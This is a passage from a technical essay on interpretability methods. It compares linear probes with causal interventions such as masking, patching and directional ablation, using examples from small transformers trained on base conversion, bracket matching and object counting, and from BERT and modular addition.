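Other procedures give the same digit. One is to take the remainder of 100 after dividing by 49, which is 2, then divide that by 7 and round down to get 0. This works for every N, B and D, and it never produces the 14. A model that only has to handle a thousand numbers and 29 bases might also use a method with no neat formula.

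Each letter and digit in the prompt is a token. The prompt N255B16D0O asks for the last digit of 255 in base 16. That digit is F, which the model should write as 15 because it writes every answer as two decimal digits. The digit after the letter D, here called the digit-position token, is the only token that gives the value of D. The two output positions are the letter O, where the model predicts the first answer digit, and the first answer digit, where it predicts the second.

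Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer models from different random weights, using numbers N from 0 to 999 and bases B from 2 to 30. Each model's test set combined 100 numbers with five bases. The model had seen all of these numbers and bases in training, but never a test number together with a test base. Two models scored 100% and the third scored 99.50%, for an average of 99.83%. The models had therefore not memorised the tested combinations, but the test did not cover larger numbers or bases.

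### What the probes found

The probes were linear regressions from the activations at each layer and position to the four quantities in the formula. For comparison, Darade and Thorat also used linear regression to predict each quantity directly from N, B and D, and repeated the probes on the same networks before training. The layers are numbered 0 to 9.

| Quantity | Where it was easiest to decode | Probe R² | R² from N, B and D alone | Gap closed by training (%) |
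|---|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | Digit-position token, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 98 |
| N/B^D | Digit-position token, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 33 at most, at layer 6 |
| ⌊N/B^D⌋ | Digit-position token, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 33 at most, at layer 6 |
| Answer | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 89 |

The last column gives Garg's measure U as a percentage, where 0% is the untrained network's score and 100% is a score of 1. U is low for the two quotients because they were already fairly easy to decode before training.

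The table appears to fit the four-step procedure well. The power is available after the first layer, the quotients are clearest two layers later, and the answer appears at the end, where the model has to output it. All the probes also score far above the regression on the raw inputs.

However, that regression is too easy to beat. A rule that predicts N when D is 0 and predicts 0 otherwise ignores the base and never divides, yet over the full range of inputs its R² for N/B^D would be about 0.97, slightly above the probe's 0.96. The rule scores well because most of the variance comes from the cases with D = 0, where the quotient is N and can be as high as 999. For any other D, the quotient is at most half of N and usually far less. A linear regression on N, B and D can't express this rule, because it would have to multiply N by a variable for whether D is 0. The rule's exact R² on the probe's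 data depends on which bases were held out, but a high score for the quotients evidently requires little more than knowing N and whether D is 0.

The perfect score for B^D has a similar weakness. The probe data contained ten bases, which allow only about fifty combinations of B and D, and the same combinations could appear in the probe's training and test examples. If the 384 numbers in each activation encode each combination distinctly enough, a linear probe can learn the value of B^D for each combination separately. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) found codes of this kind in Qwen2.5-7B, a language model. At one token, probes could read four random functions of two digits with 99% to 100% accuracy, about as well as they could read the digits' sum or difference.

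So the probes make the four-step procedure plausible but are only weak evidence for it. The next question is what information the output positions take from the digit-position token.

### Masking by layer

If the model computes a quotient, the digit-position token is a natural place to compute it. In the test prompts, D comes after N and B, so attention at this token can use all three inputs.

Darade and Thorat first blocked the output positions from attending to the token at some layers, leaving all other attention in place. They started with the first layer and added later ones, then started with the last and added earlier ones.

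| Layers masked | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83 |
| 0 | 99.83 |
| 0–1 | 73.08 |
| 0–2 | 55.85 |
| 4–9 | 99.75 |
| 2–9 | 91.04 |
| 1–9 | 35.06 |
| 0–9 | 32.06 |

Masking the last six layers barely changed accuracy. Masking the last eight lowered it by about nine points, mostly because one model fell to 82.50% while the other two stayed around 95%. When the mask also covered layer 1, accuracy fell sharply. With every layer masked, the output positions have no information about which digit to give. A typical number and base allow about four values of D, some of which share an answer, so 32% is roughly what guessing would achieve.

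Attention at layer 1 reads the activation that layer 0 produced, so the most important information is available at the token very early. The quotients are easiest to decode later, at layer 2. This only hints that the model isn't using them, because they are already quite decodable at layer 0. Masking also forces attention onto other tokens, which could disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the missing information.

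### Patching one route

A patch avoids most of this disruption because it replaces the information instead of removing it. Attention uses two vectors for every token: a key, which affects how much weight other positions give the token, and a value, which is what they receive from it. In one attention head, an output position o receives

Σⱼ aₒⱼ vⱼ, where aₒⱼ is proportional to exp(qₒ · kⱼ / √d)

Here kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, qₒ is a vector computed at the output position, and d is the length of the key. The weights aₒⱼ add up to 1.

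Darade and Thorat ran the model on two prompts, a source and a donor. They then ran the source again, but gave the output positions the donor's key and value for the digit-position token. The token's own activations and the rest of the prompt stayed as they were in the source run.

They began with layer 1 alone and donors that had the same N and B as the source but a different D and answer. The models gave the donor's answer in 67.63% of cases and kept the source's answer in 25.11%. One model again differed from the others, giving the donor's answer in only 43% of cases, compared with about 80% for the rest. Layer 1 therefore has a large influence but doesn't carry all of the information.

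This experiment can't distinguish a quotient from a plain copy of D, since changing D changes both. To tell them apart, Darade and Thorat patched all ten layers and used three donors for each source, one differing only in N, one only in B and one only in D. Every donor had a different answer from its source. All three conditions used the same sources, which the model had answered correctly.

Take N = 100, B = 7 and D = 0 as an illustration (the numbers are not from the study). In base 7, 100 is 202, and its last digit is 2, so the answer is 02. A donor with N = 101, which is 203 in base 7, has the answer 03. If the route carried the quotient N/B^D, the output positions would receive 101 instead of 100, take the remainder after dividing by 7, and produce 03. If the route carried only D, they would receive 0 as before and still produce 02.

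Donors with a different base need a second illustration, because the first divides by B⁰, which is 1 for every base, so changing the base would not change the quotient. With N = 100, B = 7 and D = 1, the rounded quotient is 14 and the answer is 00. A donor with base 8 has a rounded quotient of 12. If the output positions received the 12 and applied the source's base, 7, the answer would be 05. If they received the donor's finished digit, it would be 04. Only a route that ignores the base would leave the answer at 00.

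These were the results:

| Donor differs only in | Source's answer (%) | Donor's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.00 | 99.84 |

Changing N or B changed no answers in any of the three models, while changing D switched nearly all of them. This result is stronger than it may look because the patched route is the only way anything computed at the digit-position token can reach the answer. Only the output positions come after that token in these prompts, and a token in this kind of transformer can influence only itself and later tokens.

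Redundancy could still hide an effect, because the output positions might receive a quotient from the digit-position token and override it with information about N and B from elsewhere. Darade and Thorat also scored final answers instead of logits, so they would have missed an influence too weak to change an answer. The next experiment largely addresses the redundancy problem.

### Searching for a smaller circuit

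Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task without the rest. They worked backwards from the output positions, masking the connection from one earlier token at a time, first at layer 0 and then at more layers. They kept a connection if masking it lowered validation accuracy by more than two percentage points, and kept it at further layers as long as masking it at each one caused a large enough additional drop. They then searched backwards from each token whose connection they had kept. Finally, they masked all the other connections and tested the model on new examples.

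The remaining circuits were right 93.40% of the time while using 20.25% of the candidate connections, counting each layer separately. Ignoring layers, the three models' circuits contained 18 distinct connections, 17 of which appeared in all three models.

In these circuits, the digits of N and the last digit of B connect separately to the output positions. The digit-position token receives information only from the letter D in front of it, and also connects directly to the output. The first output position feeds the second. Because the circuit has no connection from N or B to the digit-position token, that token cannot compute a quotient, yet the model still gets more than 90% of answers right. The model therefore mostly doesn't need a quotient computed there, though one may help with some of the remaining cases.

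Darade and Thorat repeated the search with nine combinations of thresholds for each model. In 24 of the 27 runs, no connection linked the three inputs to one another before the output positions. In the other three, all from one model at the loosest threshold, a connection linked the letter N to the letter B. The search method can't show that a circuit is the smallest or the only one, and the full model may do some things differently from the reduced one.

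### What this leaves open

These experiments show where the inputs come together but not how the model combines them. Darade and Thorat did not analyse the computation at the output positions, where N, B and D all arrive. The study does not rule out that the later layers raise B to the power D, divide, round down and take the remainder, as the formula suggests. In the study's title, "computed" means only "causally used in forming the answer". The study found that the quotients can be decoded at the digit-position token but are not what that token contributes.

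The token may contain these quantities because, as Darade and Thorat point out, every position in a transformer uses the same weights. If the later layers learn to combine N, B and D for the output positions, the same weights may produce similar quantities at other positions that have access to the inputs. The quantities were also already partly decodable before training.

The training data may explain why the model would not rely on a quotient at this token. Darade and Thorat shuffled the three inputs into all six orders during training, so D came last in only a third of the prompts. In the others, the digit-position token came before N, B or both, and could not contain a quotient that depended on them. Passing on D alone works in every order. A model trained only on prompts with D at the end might have learned to use the quotient, so the result may depend on the shuffling. It doesn't seem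 to depend on depth, because a five-layer model trained with the same shuffling, which was 99.89% accurate, also switched answers only for donors with a different D.

Other studies have also found unused copies of a quantity. Merin trained five small transformers on an arithmetic task where an intermediate result is ready eight tokens before the answer. The result could be decoded at the filler tokens in between with 63% to 100% accuracy, but the models did not use it there. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, report a similar result in two language models that read short programs. In a line such as a = b + 1, the token b stores b's value, but the models mostly use that token to find the earlier line where b was assigned.

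Whether a model uses a decodable quantity can also change during training. Gomezjurado (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained an encoder-decoder transformer to halve even numbers and turn an odd number n into 3n + 1, with all numbers in base 8. After 2,000 training steps, a probe could tell odd from even in the encoder with 99.7% accuracy, while the model's answers were right only 38% of the time. The probe result is not very surprising, since the last digit of a base-8 number is enough to tell whether it is even. At step 18,000, just before the model's accuracy jumped, removing the direction that the probe read lowered the model's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. At step 22,000, removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. The task still requires the later model to distinguish odd from even numbers, so it presumably gets the information from another direction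 or from the digit itself.

### Counting objects in images

In base conversion, a quantity was easy to decode where the model did not use it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same thing in a model that counts objects. They also found activations that affect the count even though a probe can barely read the count from them.

Their model is a vision transformer, which divides an image into square tiles and treats each tile as a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the tiles, and the model takes its answer from CLS after the last of its 12 layers. Huang and Chang took a model trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on simple images of one to ten black shapes until it counted them with 100% accuracy. For patching, they used pairs of images that were identical except for one or more shapes missing from the second.

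When the first image contained objects A and B and the second only A, copying B's activation from the first run into the second changed the count from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. One would expect this, since the patch in effect adds the missing object.

Object A is the same in both images, yet copying its middle-layer activation from the two-object run into the one-object run also changed the count from 1 to 2, and the reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1. A's activation must therefore contain some information about the rest of the image, and the model must be using it. But linear probes for the total count did poorly on object tokens in these layers.

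The situation was reversed in the final layers, where probes could read the count from object tokens with more than 90% accuracy but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. At the last layer, patching them cannot change the answer, because the model takes its answer from CLS and information can no longer move between tokens. The finding is more informative for the layers just before it, where CLS could still have received information from the object tokens. Probes could also read the count from CLS with more than 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching CLS changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that CLS is still receiving information from the object tokens in the middle layers, which would override a patch made at that stage.

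One possible explanation for the weak probe scores in the middle layers is that the object tokens do not contain the exact count. Patching one object from an image with four objects into an image containing only that object raised the count from 1 to 2, and none of the patch combinations tested restored it to 4. This would fit tokens that hold rough information, such as whether the image contains other objects, which a probe for the exact total would largely miss.

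The probes may also have been too weak. They were trained on only about 750 images, with activations of 768 numbers each, and Merin's experiments show how much a probe can miss even with more data. Merin took arithmetic word problems and made ten versions of each, differing in a single digit. At the last token of the prompt, an ordinary probe read that digit with 12% to 27% accuracy, where chance is 10%. When Merin subtracted the average activation of the ten versions, which removes everything they have in common, average accuracy rose to between 79% and 88% in three of the four language models tested, and was higher still in the fourth. The activations had contained the digit, but differences between problems had hidden it from the ordinary probe.

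Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of images on one trained model, so it is unclear how widely the pattern holds. Probing the middle-layer tokens on many more images, and for simpler properties such as whether the image contains more than one object, would help to show what those tokens contribute.

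## Bracket matching: what removing a decoded variable shows

Ablating a decodable quantity is a simpler test than patching in its value from another run, as the base-conversion experiments did. If accuracy falls, the model seems to need the quantity, and if accuracy holds up, the quantity looks like a by-product. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the quantity, but experiments on bracket matching show that it often doesn't, because a model can store a quantity in more directions than one probe reads.

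### The bracket language

The Dyck language is the set of bracket strings in which every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type and no two pairs cross. It includes ([]{}) but not ([)]. A model trained on the language reads a string from left to right and predicts the next symbol. If that symbol is a closing bracket, it must match the most recent bracket that is still open. Researchers call that open bracket the top of the stack, because a program can track open brackets with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at its top end.

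| Symbol just read | ( | [ | ] | { | } | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (number of open brackets) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Most recent unclosed bracket | ( | [ | ( | { | ( | none |

The depth is 2 after both [ and {, but the correct closing bracket is ] in one case and } in the other. A model therefore can't choose the closing bracket from the current depth alone. Another variable, distance, counts the steps between two brackets in a tree that records which pairs contain which. In ([{}]), the outermost brackets are 2 steps apart in this tree, although they are five positions apart in the string.

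In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on this task. The main version of the task had 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10, and the harder versions had up to 40 types and a depth of 18. The main measure was long-distance accuracy, which covers only closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners. The main models scored between 98.2% and 100%, depending on their size.

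Sharma and colleagues describe depth, distance and the top of the stack as decodable, but the scores differ widely. A linear probe on the residual stream after the second layer identified the top of the stack with 100% accuracy. The attention weights also showed it, since the second layer placed about 98% or more of its attention on the matching opening bracket. Depth had an R² of 0.44 in the main model and between 0.71 and 0.89 in the harder versions. The evidence that distance is decodable is weak. The predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the true values, but R² was −0.17, which is worse than always guessing the average.

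Even when a probe reads depth accurately, that is weak evidence that the model has learned to track it. Depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so any activation that roughly adds up the earlier tokens will contain it. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that a probe of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, could read depth with an R² of 0.86 before the model was trained. By contrast, the R² for the number of positions back to the most recent unclosed bracket was 0.03 before training and 0.68 afterwards.

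### Removing what the probes read

Suppose w is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction a probe reads. Ablating this direction changes an activation h to

h′ = h − (h · w) w

The edited activation has no component along w and is otherwise the same. To ablate several perpendicular directions, one subtracts the component along each of them. Sharma and colleagues did this for depth and distance. For the top of the stack, they masked one attention connection, so that the position making the prediction could not attend to the matching opening bracket. These were the changes in long-distance accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1:

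| Intervention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ablate the depth direction | 0.000 |
| Ablate 2 distance directions | 0.000 |
| Ablate 2 random directions | −0.197 |
| Ablate 8 distance directions | −0.015 |
| Ablate 8 random directions | −0.485 |
| Mask attention to the matching bracket | −0.967 |
| Mask attention to a random position | −0.014 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models depend on attention to the top of the stack, while depth and distance are decodable but not causally necessary. The result for attention is convincing, although the comparison with masking a random position adds less than it seems to. A random position receives almost no attention in these models, so masking it would change little.

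A patching experiment supports the same account. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket, then restored the original activation at the position where the model makes its prediction. Restoring it before the second layer's attention never corrected the prediction, so the bracket's type had not yet reached that position. Restoring it afterwards always corrected the prediction, but they point out that this was guaranteed because no later step brings in information from other positions.

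A result in an appendix complicates the conclusion about depth and distance. Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the second layer's queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares. The attention weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. They take this to mean that the directions help compute where attention goes. But they don't report the effect of removing random dimensions from the queries and keys. Since the activations have only 64 numbers, removing any 8 or 32 dimensions could cause some of the drop.

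Attention could plausibly use depth to match brackets, because the matching bracket is the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. A model that labels every bracket with its depth could search for that label. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) proves that a two-layer transformer can generate bracket languages of limited depth. The first layer in its construction supplies each bracket's type and depth.

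The zeros in the table are compatible with this. Sharma and colleagues probed and ablated depth and distance after the last layer, when attention had already found the matching bracket. An ablation there tests only whether the final output step depends on the directions. Long-distance accuracy would also not measure some uses of depth, such as recognising that the string has reached its maximum depth and another bracket can't be opened.

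### Refitting the probe

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) questions whether such ablations remove the variable. Training a new probe on the edited activations tests this. If the variable is gone, the probe should do no better than chance.

Jiang applied it to models trained on three tasks. In one, the model outputs the running parity of a string of bits. In another, each token reorders three objects and the model outputs their current arrangement. In the bracket task, it outputs the current depth. Each model had four layers and one of five architectures: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which carries a running state forward instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Jiang trained each combination from four random starting points, which gives 60 models.

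After Jiang ablated the direction that the original probe read, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of the 60 models. For depth in the transformer, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the ablation. A probe with several classes reads several directions, and a new probe could still recover the variable after all of them were removed.

Jiang explains this with an activation of two numbers. Let y be 1 or −1, and let the model store it twice:

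h = (y, y)

If the probe happens to read only the first number, then w = (1, 0), and ablating it gives

h′ = (0, y)

The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second number. Accuracy collapses if the model's later layers read the first number, but nothing changes if they read the second. The variable y was available throughout and the model used it in both cases, though a researcher might conclude from these results that the model needs y in the first case and doesn't use it in the second.

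The example requires a probe that ignores one of the copies. A probe that weighted them equally would read the direction (1, 1), and removing that would leave (0, 0), with nothing to recover. For real activations, let δ be the difference between the average activation when y is 1 and the average when y is −1. Ablation changes this difference to

δ′ = δ − (δ · w) w

which is zero only if w points along δ. A trained classifier rarely points exactly that way, because it also tries to avoid directions in which the activations vary for unrelated reasons. As long as δ′ isn't zero, a new linear probe has something to work with, though only the refit shows how much.

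Refitting the probe after an ablation can undermine conclusions drawn from large drops in the model's accuracy as well as from small ones. In the transformer that outputs depth, ablating one direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, but the refitted probe decoded depth as accurately as before. The model's later layers depended on that direction, but depth was still available after the ablation.

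*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer on strings that interleave several independent sets of brackets. Pairs of different types may cross, and a closing bracket is valid whenever its own type has one open, so the valid next symbols depend on the depth of each type. Singh ablated the main direction of a depth probe just before the output step. The share of strings on which the model got every position right fell to almost zero, which Singh interprets as proof of necessity. Ablating random directions had no effect.

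Singh takes the collapse as a sign that the model had no alternative encoding. But the output step has fixed weights, so it could not switch to another copy, and Singh didn't refit the probe to look for one. Counting only perfect strings also exaggerates the damage. A model that was right 95% of the time at each of 50 positions, with independent errors, would complete only about 8% of strings without a mistake.

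Sharma and colleagues ablated the direction from which a probe had decoded the top of the stack, and the effect was much smaller than that of masking attention. They take this as evidence that the model uses the variable in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream. However, the ablation can't have removed the variable. The model chooses its closing bracket from this same activation, through an output step that works much like a linear probe, so the bracket type must still have been decodable wherever the model still chose correctly.

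### Removing directions until no probe works

If one direction isn't enough, one can keep going. The procedure is called iterative nullspace projection, and *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced it, already warned that removing a single classifier's direction does not suffice. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the variable.
2. Remove the directions the probe reads from every activation.
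3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance, or than always guessing the most common class.

The researcher then removes all the collected directions from the running model and measures its accuracy. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed this test in *Amnesic Probing* to find out whether BERT needs grammatical information to identify the words in a text.

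The procedure can remove a large part of an activation, which would damage a model whatever the removed directions contained. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions. BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions, normally identified 94% of the words. It identified 62% after they removed 264 directions for basic parts of speech, and 90% after they removed 264 random ones. For grammatical relations, the procedure removed 738 directions and accuracy fell to 7%, but removing 738 random directions also reduced it to 12%, so most of the drop came from the number of directions removed.

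They also found a variable that BERT didn't seem to need at that point. A probe was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing this information left word accuracy at 94%. Across six grammatical properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property reduced word accuracy.

As another check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output step. If accuracy recovered, the missing labels could account for the loss. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the removal had probably also erased other useful information.

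Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these experiments and compared the iterative method with more economical ones. Mean projection removes one direction per class, namely the difference between that class's average activation and the average of all the others. In the two-class case, this is the vector δ itself. The table gives BERT's word accuracy after each removal, in per cent:

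| What they removed | Grammatical relations | Detailed parts of speech | Basic parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from the iterative method | 9 | 15 | 73 |
| As many random directions | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Directions from mean projection | 79 | 65 | 87 |
| As many random directions | 94 | 94 | 94 |

In two of the three cases, removing random directions did more damage than the iterative method, so those results don't show whether BERT needs the property. For grammatical relations, mean projection used 41 directions, while the iterative method used 779 projections. Mean projection still reduced a new probe's accuracy from 77% to 14%, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common relation. Removing so few random directions hardly affects the model, so the loss from removing the property is easy to recognise. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a variable,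 gave similar results.

### What larger removals cost

Jiang used the iterative method on the models for parity, permutations and bracket depth, at a layer where the variable was easy to read. The activations had 128 numbers, and Jiang stopped after 100 directions if a probe still worked. The cost to the model is a relative drop:

drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

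A drop of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model has fallen to chance. These are some of the results, averaged over the four models of each kind:

| Task and architecture | Directions removed | Drop | Drop for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, transformer | 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Depth, transformer | 100 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Depth, LSTM | 32 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
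| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Permutations, transformer | 96 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

On parity and permutations, Jiang reports that ablating a single direction caused drops of at most 0.05. The larger removals caused drops of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while ablating random directions caused drops of at most 0.04. An appendix lists larger losses from ablating a single direction on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, apparently from the same kind of model. The contrast between single-direction and larger removals may therefore be less extreme than in the main results, but the refit result doesn't depend on it.

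These models unsurprisingly need the variable, since in every case it is the answer they have to give. On parity and permutations, Jiang also removed it mostly at the last layer, just before the output. This makes the tasks a good test of the method, because a model that outputs parity must have parity available at the end, so a near-zero drop from removing it there must mean the removal failed.

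Many of the larger removals were incomplete too. On the depth task, every run reached the limit of 100 directions, yet a new probe on the transformer could still identify the depth 31% of the time, compared with about 24% from knowing only the position in the string. The comparison at 32 directions is fairer because removing that many random directions does little harm, but it leaves even more of the variable in place.

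On parity, a new probe for the LSTM still got 86% right after 100 directions were removed, but the model had lost nearly all of its accuracy above chance. Most of the information was still there, and the model's output step could no longer use it. Jiang found the same weakness in single-direction ablation, so a large drop after an incomplete removal isn't proof of necessity either. Mamba-2 provides cleaner evidence. On parity and permutations, new probes fell almost to chance, the models lost 97% to 98% of their accuracy above chance, and removing random directions lowered it by no more than 2%.

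The opposite happened in one of the four Mamba models trained on parity. Removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, where chance is 50%, but did not change the model's accuracy. Jiang concludes that parity was no longer linearly decodable at that layer and that the model could still solve the task. However, the removal was at the last layer, followed only by a rescaling step and the output layer, so those steps must have recovered parity from the edited activation. Either the rescaling made parity linearly decodable again, or the output layer used a direction that the trained probes had missed.

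In larger pretrained models, the variable is harder to remove. Jiang trained Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M further on parity and removed up to 256 of their 768 dimensions. The drops were 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, compared with less than 0.03 when random directions were removed. Across the parity and depth tasks, probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. Removing a single direction from Mamba had caused almost no drop, but the activations varied no more along that direction than along a random one, so the removal had barely changed them.

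### Depth as the answer and depth as a means

Jiang's results are compatible with Sharma and colleagues' finding that removing depth does not hurt performance, because the models perform different tasks. Jiang's models have to output the depth, which is 2 after both ([ and [(, and their task doesn't require identifying which bracket to close. Sharma and colleagues' models have to choose the type of the closing bracket, so by the last layer depth has at most helped to find the answer, whereas in Jiang's models it is the answer.

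To test directly how much the training target matters, Jiang trained some transformers to output the type of the bracket at the top of the stack and others to output the depth, using the same bracket strings. Jiang then probed both for the top of the stack, using test strings in which neither bracket counts nor the last four symbols indicated the answer. At the third of four layers, probe accuracy was 96% in the models trained on type and 54% in those trained on depth, where chance is 50%. The difference did not reappear when Jiang trained two pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights and compared them at similar task accuracy, so it may be specific to small models.

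Sharma and colleagues don't report refitting their probes after ablation, so their evidence on depth and distance supports a narrower claim than theirs, which is that the output step doesn't rely on the particular directions those probes read. For distance, they also found that removing random directions did much more damage. The models may still use depth earlier, to direct attention, as the query and key experiment suggests.

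The refit objection doesn't affect the masking result, because masking blocks a route between two positions and can be interpreted even if the model has other copies of the variable. If the position making the prediction could have obtained the bracket's type elsewhere, accuracy would have stayed high. It fell almost to zero, so in these models the second layer's attention to the matching bracket is necessary for the prediction.

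A sharper test of depth would remove it before the second layer's attention, confirm with a new probe that it was gone, and compare the resulting loss with that from removing random directions. Ji and colleagues ran a similar test in Pythia-1B, but on the whole stack rather than depth alone. They fitted a code with 24 directions to represent which stack positions were occupied and by which bracket types. They removed these directions from the outputs of eight components in the early layers, before the attention heads that retrieve the bracket. The model's accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

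Ji and colleagues checked the removal with fixed probes instead of training new ones, so they can't say how much information about the stack was still available in other directions. Their result does show that removing information from the residual stream before the model has used it can greatly affect bracket matching. But such edits can also change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

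### Different attention patterns for the same answers

Sharma and colleagues' models put nearly all their attention weight on the matching bracket, which looks like the method a person would expect. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a transformer can solve the task without any such attention pattern.

Their main theorem concerns two-layer transformers in which the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. In the second layer, attention adds up contributions from all the earlier brackets, and a normalisation step rescales the sum to a fixed length. A pair that has already closed should make no difference to later predictions. Let s be the combined contribution of one such pair and v the contribution of everything else. If the string contains β extra copies of the pair, the rescaled sum is

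(v + βs) / ‖v + βs‖

If s is not zero, this approaches s/‖s‖ as β grows, whatever v is. But v contains the information about which bracket is still open, so the model would eventually be unable to determine the answer. Therefore s must be zero for the model to be right on strings of every length, so the contributions of an opening bracket and its partner must cancel. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. They also prove that it is sufficient, given a suitable first layer and a large enough MLP after the attention step.

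Many attention patterns can satisfy the condition, including uniform attention, which gives every earlier token the same weight. The closed pairs then cancel, the sum contains only the brackets still open, and the MLP can compute which is the most recent. When Wen and colleagues trained transformers with attention fixed to be uniform, the models were more than 99% accurate, even though their attention weights showed no trace of a stack.

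Ordinary training also produced varied patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models from 40 random starting points on strings with two types of bracket and a maximum depth of 4. All predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly. To compare two models, they added up the squared differences between their attention weights on the same string. The average was 2.20 for models with information about token positions and 2.27 for models without it, not far below the 2.85 for random attention patterns. Most patterns did not resemble a stack. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer to supply a separate code for each combination of type and depth, the average fell to 0.24, so the variety depends partly on how much freedom the model has.

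Behavioural experiments showed differences between the models that were not visible in their accuracy on short strings. On strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length, the models did considerably worse, and those that violated the balance condition more tended to make more mistakes. Wen and colleagues then penalised models during training for changing their predictions when closed pairs appeared at the start of a string. With this penalty, the models violated the balance condition less and were more accurate on long strings.

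An attention pattern is therefore weak evidence about a model's procedure until someone intervenes on it. A model without a stack-like pattern may still track the open brackets, and other models may not work the same way as one that has the pattern. Masking helps to distinguish the procedures. In a model that relies on balance, masking one half of a closed pair would leave the other half uncancelled, so many different connections should matter. In Sharma and colleagues' models, however, masking a random connection had almost no effect on performance.

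The models they trained on the same task did not always rely on the same layer. One of the additional bracket models reached similar accuracy with its specialised attention in the first layer instead of the second. They found a partly similar difference among four models trained to match a verb to its subject in simple template sentences. Masking the second layer's attention to the subject reduced three of these models to chance accuracy. The fourth also got information about the subject through its first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they masked both layers' attention to it.

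## Modular addition: the same answers from different procedures

The bracket models that Wen and colleagues trained made different mistakes on long strings, so researchers could still tell some of them apart by their behaviour. For modular addition, researchers can train models whose answers don't differ at all. The task is to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, the modulus. On a clock face, where p is 12, 10 + 3 is 1. If p is 59, there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, and researchers have trained many transformers that get all of them right. Since 2023 they have disagreed about whether these models use one procedure or several.

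### What behaviour leaves open

One limit of behavioural evidence is that two systems can match on every input tested and differ on others. Edward Moore made this precise in 1956, in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. Each input symbol moves it to a new state, and its output depends on that state. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same outputs in that experiment but different outputs in a further one. Suppose a researcher has tested a parity machine on strings of up to 30 symbols. The results fit equally well a machine that also keeps track of the length and always answers "even" after the thirtieth symbol.

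The proof relies on machines of unlimited size. If the experimenter knows the number of states, and the machine can get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment can identify the machine, but can't distinguish it from others that behave identically on every input.

The modular addition model can receive only 3,481 inputs, so we can test it on all of them. As with parity, though, the tests don't show how the model gets its answers.

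Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, proved a general result about this second limit. Psychologists were debating whether people store mental images in a form like a picture or as a set of abstract statements. Anderson described a theory of the mind as a set of internal representations plus three processes: E encodes a stimulus S as a representation, T transforms one representation into another, and D turns a representation into a response. A rival theory has different representations and its own encoding, E\*. Suppose a one-to-one function f translates the first theory's representations into the second's, so that E\*(S) = f(E(S)) for every stimulus, and that both f and its inverse are computable. Then define

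T\* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹

D\* = D ∘ f⁻¹

where the rightmost operation comes first. If T turns x into y, then T\* turns f(x) into f(y), and D\* gives the same response to f(y) as D gives to y. The two theories therefore predict the same response to every stimulus. They also go through corresponding steps, so they can predict the same reaction times, provided that the rival's processes are fast enough to fit the translation into each step.

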